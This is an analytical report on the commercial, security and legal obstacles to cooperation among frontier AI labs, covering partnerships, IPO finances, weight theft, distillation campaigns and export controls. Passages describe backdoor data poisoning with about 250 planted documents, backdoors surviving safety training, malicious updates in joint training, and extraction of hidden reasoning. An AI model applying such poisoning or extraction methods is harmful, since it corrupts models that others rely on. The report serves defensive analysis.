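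Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure changes in AI companies' openness with an index of 100 kinds of information a company might disclose. In 2023 the highest scores among ten companies were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects new questions and newly added companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing.

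In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Commerce can also favour openness. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on the index as the rest for disclosing how they built their models, perhaps because business customers want to know where a model's data came from before they rely on it.

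### Contracts against competing use

A lab that sells access to its model has to stop customers from using its answers to build a substitute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have contracts that forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. Meta put a similar restriction in the early licences for its open-weight Llama models but relaxed it in 2024.

Such terms can cover much more than distillation. Suppose OpenAI wanted to use Anthropic's Claude to write part of the software for its next training run. Even if Claude's answers never appeared in the training data, they would help build a competitor to Claude. The two companies would need a special agreement, which Anthropic would have little reason to sign.

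In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. Later that month the two companies published the results of tests on each other's models, so this testing could continue even though Anthropic refused to help OpenAI build new models.

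### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried a much closer division of labour. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft supplied money and data centres, so OpenAI didn't have to build its own, and OpenAI supplied models, which saved Microsoft from having to train its own frontier model. Microsoft used the models in its search engine, office software and programming tools, and sold access to them through its cloud service, Azure. By 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider.

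The original deal had an unusual exception under which Microsoft's licence would no longer apply if OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI, as AI Productivity explains. This was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the control of OpenAI's non-profit board, but it also let OpenAI end Microsoft's licence just when the technology became most valuable. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a very useful product with fairly limited abilities could also pass that test.

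Microsoft and OpenAI soon competed for the same customers, since both sold access to OpenAI's models. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own models, and named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was supplying, and in January 2025 the two companies ended Microsoft's exclusive right to provide it.

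Later that year OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to become a more conventional company. Billions of dollars from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the change, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends*. In the October settlement, described by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI.

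The settlement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to keep its models below a computing limit, which was well above what the leading models used at the time.

Four months later Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use large numbers of Amazon's chips. According to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but didn't sue. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft announced new terms under which OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

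| | Original partnership | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud | Microsoft's only | Other clouds allowed, but the API stays on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, with products normally reaching Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Ends at AGI | Lasts until 2032, even after AGI | Lasts until 2032, but OpenAI can license others too |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Payments no longer depend on it |

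In the October settlement, Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI. A lab can therefore share even its most closely guarded knowledge if the other side offers enough. Microsoft had provided years of investment and computing in return for these rights, and gained them before it became a serious competitor in training models. Neither company would be likely to offer such terms to a frontier lab today.

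### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic depends on several large companies that compete with it. Amazon and Google had the two largest stakes when it went public on 19 November, together owning nearly 30% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*).

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% |
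| Value at the offer price | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Amount invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Votes | None | None |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with the company | $110 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Competing models | Nova and Ergo | Gemini |

Google competes more directly with Anthropic, because Gemini is one of the three leading model families. It still profits when Anthropic does well, because it owns shares in the company, rents it computing capacity and sells its models. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on each sale and can see some of Anthropic's prices. Anthropic warns investors that they might favour their own models or serve their own computing needs first.

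AI Central argues that when one AI company owns a stake in another, their incentives align without any agreement between them. Under the race model, the effect appears to be small. If Google would otherwise gain nothing from a safe win by Anthropic, its enmity would be 1, and owning 13.4 per cent of Anthropic would reduce this to about 0.87. With a lead of 0.2, Anthropic could then choose a safety level of 0.23 instead of 0.20.

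Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so Google can't use them to make Anthropic cooperate. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into investments like this, still thinks they create deep conflicts of interest.

### What Anthropic could afford to delay

The share sale also made Anthropic publish detailed accounts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies must file before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. An update a week later showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and commitments to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reported that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments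 and had made an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic could afford a delay of a few months. Its revenue had grown by $5.4 billion since the second quarter. If a late model prevented another such increase for one quarter, the lost revenue would equal about 4 per cent of the company's cash. Investors also seem to accept short delays. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had put off pretraining a frontier model for more than a month to improve its security, and warned that pauses could reduce revenue and help competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Less than four weeks later, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares.

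Amodei hopes labs can gain a delay of a year or two, but a delay that long would be far more dangerous for Anthropic if it slowed down alone. Its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so it has to keep growing to meet them. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave, while many of the company's costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that slow growth could leave Anthropic short of cash and at risk of defaulting on its financing.

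Some of Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive or harder to get if its revenue falls short. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to let Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of lease payments with notes, a form of debt. The interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full amount, that would add about $1.7 billion a year. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

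If every lab slowed down, Anthropic's customers would have no better model to switch to, though they might still put off new spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would limit its pace only if the whole industry did. He also read its business plan as depending on AI that improves itself, the process Amodei wants to slow. Anthropic has since adopted its 14-day wait alone, so Mowshowitz was not entirely right, although a wait that short sacrifices little.

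Duties to shareholders are a weaker obstacle than these contracts. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had to accept, even if they thought he would run it badly, while directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations.

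The founders also control Anthropic through a single special share, and ordinary shareholders have no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Those shareholders can't dismiss directors who delay a model, but they can sell their shares. That would reduce the value of employees' shares and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. OpenAI avoids that pressure for now because Altman has ruled out a public share sale this year. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that he called it "ill-advised" while safety concerns were so prominent.

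Amazon can afford to publish the weights of its Ergo model because it earns most of its money elsewhere, and some people who download Ergo will rent Amazon's computers to run it. Anthropic would find it harder to give away its best model because it needs sales of that model to pay for computing.

### The cost of working together

Even labs that wanted to train a model together would have to reconcile their code and hardware. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which need different software to perform well. It told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A partner lab would have the same difficulty with code it hadn't written.

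Joint work is also hard to schedule. Anthropic usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices. Two labs that agreed on a joint run today might have to wait more than a year for enough free processors, or pay extra to start sooner.

Google faced some of these problems when it merged its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. They had developed separate language models for years but released a joint one, Gemini, that December. Google already owned both laboratories, so it could decide whose methods to use and didn't have to divide the profits. Independent companies would have to negotiate both.

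Dividing credit is difficult because the parts of a joint model depend on each other. Suppose a model made by labs A and B earns $100 million, and that A alone would have earned $60 million and B alone $50 million. A can say that it added $50 million to what B would have earned, and B that it added $40 million. These claims leave $10 million unassigned. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each partner adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

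A's share = (60 + 50) / 2 = $55 million

B's share = (50 + 40) / 2 = $45 million

Labs could divide all the earnings from a joint project using estimates of what each would have earned alone, but they would have to agree on those estimates, and each would gain by exaggerating its own. Researchers face a similar problem with authorship, because recognition helps them find their next job and a secret joint project gives them little they can show to anyone else.

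Some of the labs' leaders also distrust each other. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was developing AI safely. Musk helped found OpenAI, later sued it and now runs a competitor. Old disagreements matter most in arrangements that depend heavily on goodwill, such as a merger or a joint research programme. They may have contributed to the failure of the 2023 merger approach, although Sutskever mentioned only practical obstacles.

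### Staff who change employers

Labs share some knowledge without agreeing to, because their researchers change jobs. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees break the law if they take files with them, but they may use their general skills and experience in the new job. Someone who has spent a year on an approach that failed can save the new employer from spending a year on it too, without revealing any documents.

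Almeida and Kogut (1999) used patents to trace the careers of semiconductor engineers and found that moves between companies helped spread ideas within regions, especially Silicon Valley. AI labs also have strong reasons to hire engineers for the ideas they bring. Karpf notes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, joint planning increases research if more than half of the benefit of one company's research leaks to a competitor. Staff who move between labs increase this leak, so frequent moves should strengthen the case for cooperation. Labs can also try to reduce the leak by delaying such moves. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some British staff not to work for up to a year before they joined a competitor.

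High pay at AI labs may weaken outside testing. Karpf says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an embedded evaluator who earns a fifth as much as lab employees with similar skills will eventually apply to join them, and may be reluctant to offend a future employer. Paying evaluators more would reduce the temptation, but if the labs supplied the money, the evaluators would depend on them financially.

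### Deals that suit both sides

Commercial interest also leads rivals to work together. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the competing model Grok, are the clearest case. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI's computing over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. SpaceXAI can't train Grok on the processors it rents to Anthropic, so it presumably values the rent more than the extra training.

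SpaceXAI can charge for computing capacity and get that capacity back when the contract ends. Labs also gained from adopting shared agent standards, which make each lab's model more useful without revealing how it works. A joint pretraining run would save money too, but it would make the partners' products more alike.

If two labs each planned to spend $3 billion on pretraining, sharing one run would save each of them $1.5 billion, or about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion. Anthropic could easily lose more than that if customers saw less reason to choose Claude over a competitor built on the same base model. At $30 billion per run, the saving would be 22 per cent of revenue, and the risk might be worth taking. If the largest run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as Forethought expects, even the leading labs may be unable to pay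 for one alone.

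## Security obstacles

If several labs used a method like DiLoCo to train a model together, each would hold a complete copy of the weights, and a thief would need to steal only one. Nobody can recall weights once they are posted online.

Model weights have leaked after developers shared them with outsiders. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its first Llama model to approved researchers, somebody posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the non-profit research organisation RAND counted at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time.

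### How the risk grows with each partner

Suppose that each organisation holding the weights has a chance p of losing them to a thief in any year, and that a theft from one makes a theft from another no more or less likely. The chance that all n organisations keep the weights safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder has a 5 per cent annual risk, five holders have a combined annual risk of about 23 per cent. Over three years, the risk is 14 per cent for one holder and 54 per cent for five.

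Real thefts aren't independent, so the true risk could be lower or higher. If all five organisations used the same cloud software and a thief could get in only through a flaw in it, the risk would stay at 5 per cent, because all five would be safe or exposed together. But partners differ in how careful they are. If four have a 5 per cent risk and the fifth has a 20 per cent risk, the combined risk is 35 per cent. A joint model better than anything the partners could build alone would also attract more determined thieves. If that raised each partner's risk to 10 per cent, the combined risk for five would be 41 per cent.

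Training methods are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a leading model are so large that a lab can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At 1 megabyte per second, copying a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But an engineer can memorise a model's design, and RAND notes that many more people need to know the design than need to read the weights. A later RAND report adds that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people. Partners in a joint training run would have to exchange much of it before they could start.

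### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The methods include bribing staff, breaking in through a supplier, finding a less secure copy, and plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop |
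|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

If a lab at security level 4 gives its weights to a partner at level 2, an organised criminal group may be able to steal them from the partner. Labs in a joint project would therefore have to all reach the same level or keep the weights with the most secure partner.

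Outsiders can't easily tell what security level a lab has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker could only estimate it because labs don't state it publicly, and said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Anthropic gave some indication in May 2025, when it said its protections for Claude Opus 4 should stop sophisticated criminals but not states or the most sophisticated insiders, which is close to level 3. It has since moved sensitive training to isolated groups of computers, but that alone doesn't amount to a higher level. Level 5 still seems some way off, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only the first revision of a standard for reaching it.

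### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Chinese companies had distilled their models. Toner (2026) explained to a US Senate committee that the three companies treated this as a breach of their terms of service because these customers were training competing models.

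Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns.

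| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, because a student model learns more from those steps than from the answer alone. Anthropic normally hides the full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new conversations. Anthropic also accused both companies of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping the exchanges for training.

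The American government supports the main accusation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation that month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). China has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

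The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. That is only 2 per cent of the text used to pretrain the Swiss model Apertus, but a huge amount for post-training, in which a few thousand good examples can make a difference. Distillation could therefore explain much of a model's skill at reasoning and programming, but the company would still have had to build the base model.

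Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people also accuse American labs of training on material taken without permission. This weakens the labs' moral complaint more than their safety complaint. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't transfer with them.

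### How distillation brought rivals together

In February 2026 Anthropic said it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other labs and cloud companies. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging this information through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) called for shared norms that discourage unauthorised copying but not the distillation that labs allow.

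The labs had good reason to work together, because distillers spread their requests across several providers. Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts at each of three labs. A lab that finds the 1,000 on its own service can share the payment details and internet addresses behind them, which may help the other two find the remaining 2,000. Sharing these details reveals almost nothing about how the lab trains its models.

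A lab also can't fully protect itself by improving only its own defences. Anthropic watched Zhipu try to distil cyber skills from its Fable model and give up. Zhipu then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A model distilled from GPT also competes with Claude, so Anthropic benefits when OpenAI's defences improve.

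Even this cooperation has legal limits. Hindustan Times reported that the companies were holding back information because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. Each lab can ban an account on its own, but an agreement among labs to refuse service to a particular competitor might look like a conspiracy to exclude it.

### Corrupted contributions

Partners can also do harm through what they contribute. Hanson predicted on the blog Overcoming Bias that AI developers would share learned content. In 2008 a reader of the blog asked whether security would be a large barrier, and pointed out that it isn't easy to check such content for malicious tricks planted by a clever adversary.

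An attacker can plant examples in a model's training data to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase triggers different behaviour. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to do this in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack didn't need more documents for the largest model, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and more dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant. However, Anthropic researchers had shown in 2024 that backdoors can survive ordinary safety training.

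A small partner could therefore do as much damage as a large one. A partner that supplied 1 per cent of a billion documents could hide 250 harmful ones among its 10 million. If the other partners read 1,000 of those 10 million at random, they would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. In a project like FlexOlmo, where owners keep their data private, the other partners couldn't read any of the documents.

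In a joint training run, a partner could also send a false update. Suppose ten partners average their changes to one weight. Nine raise it by 0.1, but the tenth reports a fall of 5, so the average is a fall of 0.41. The median is still a rise of 0.1, which cancels the attack, but using it would also ignore an honest partner whose unusual data produced a different change. The program that scored updates for Covenant-72B measured whether each one reduced the model's errors. Such a test can catch an update that makes the model worse, but may miss one that improves it and also adds a backdoor.

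In the United States, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to use this weakness against suspected distillers by subtly altering the answers they get, so that the copied data is worth less. A legitimate customer whom a lab wrongly suspected would also get worse answers, and might never find out.

### What governments allow

The United States requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. For several years, Chinese companies got around this by renting the same chips in data centres elsewhere, especially in South-East Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this rental.

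Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their peak speed, that many chips would take about 19 days to repeat the training of Covenant-72B and about 50 years to repeat that of Grok 4. The limit applies to the combined computing of data centres that share work, so partners couldn't stay under it by splitting a training run among them.

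Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Officials will decide each application on its merits, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so some arrangements may survive. But companies can't assume a practice will stay legal just because officials once seemed to accept it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department previously advised that export rules didn't cover renting out computing power. The department now says that supplying chips abroad for Chinese customers to use remotely has been illegal since 2023.

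The government has also reversed its policy on exporting model weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that would have required developers to get a licence to export the closed weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally have approved exports only to a short list of allies. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Foreign companies that train models for Chinese companies still risk being put on an American trade blacklist if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

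A large joint training run between an American and a Chinese lab is therefore unrealistic for now. Testing each other's models is easier, but only for the American labs, which can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it without asking Moonshot. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Moonshot would need a special arrangement to test Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of copying Claude's reasoning and would have little reason to offer one. The two sides could still warn each other about dangerous incidents, which wouldn't require sharing chips or weights.

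### Giving access without giving a copy

Labs can reduce these risks by letting partners use a model without holding its weights, usually through an API. OpenAI gives outsiders access to its most capable models this way to keep control of the weights and source code, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. An API doesn't prevent distillation, but labs have become better at hiding the most useful data. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic said in October that distillers were getting 90 to 99 per cent less of Claude's reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

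These defences cost money and inconvenience honest users. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer did nothing wrong. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, which could mean hundreds in every million. It doesn't know how long the defences will work, and they can't stop distillers from buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

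The same filters could hinder cross-testing. A rival lab's testers would send thousands of similar, difficult questions and might want to see the model's reasoning, which is also how distillers behave. The labs would have to exempt the testers' accounts and trust the testers not to train on the answers. Some tests, such as studies of a model's internal activity, also need more than API access. Embedded evaluators can run these on the lab's own machines, so no copy of the model leaves the lab, but each evaluator is another insider whom a thief could bribe or deceive.

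Secure hardware is more useful when the weights have to run on somebody else's machines. Some recent processors keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected area. They can also prove to the model's owner which software they are running before the owner sends the key. A lab could then run its model in a partner's data centre without letting the partner's staff read the weights. The model would run somewhat slower, and faults would be harder to diagnose. The protection is weakest against the partner itself, which has physical access to the machines. In 2025, university researchers extracted secret keys from several such processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

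A lab can't lock methods or dangerous discoveries inside a chip, so the best available protection is to disclose them in stages. A lab with a cheaper way to train models could first show a partner its results, then run a small test on a problem the partner chose, and hand over the full method only after signing a contract. If the talks failed early, the lab would have given away little. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their cryptography findings in stages, starting with the government. Staged disclosure takes time, however, and people still waiting for the details can't check the claim or repair their own systems.
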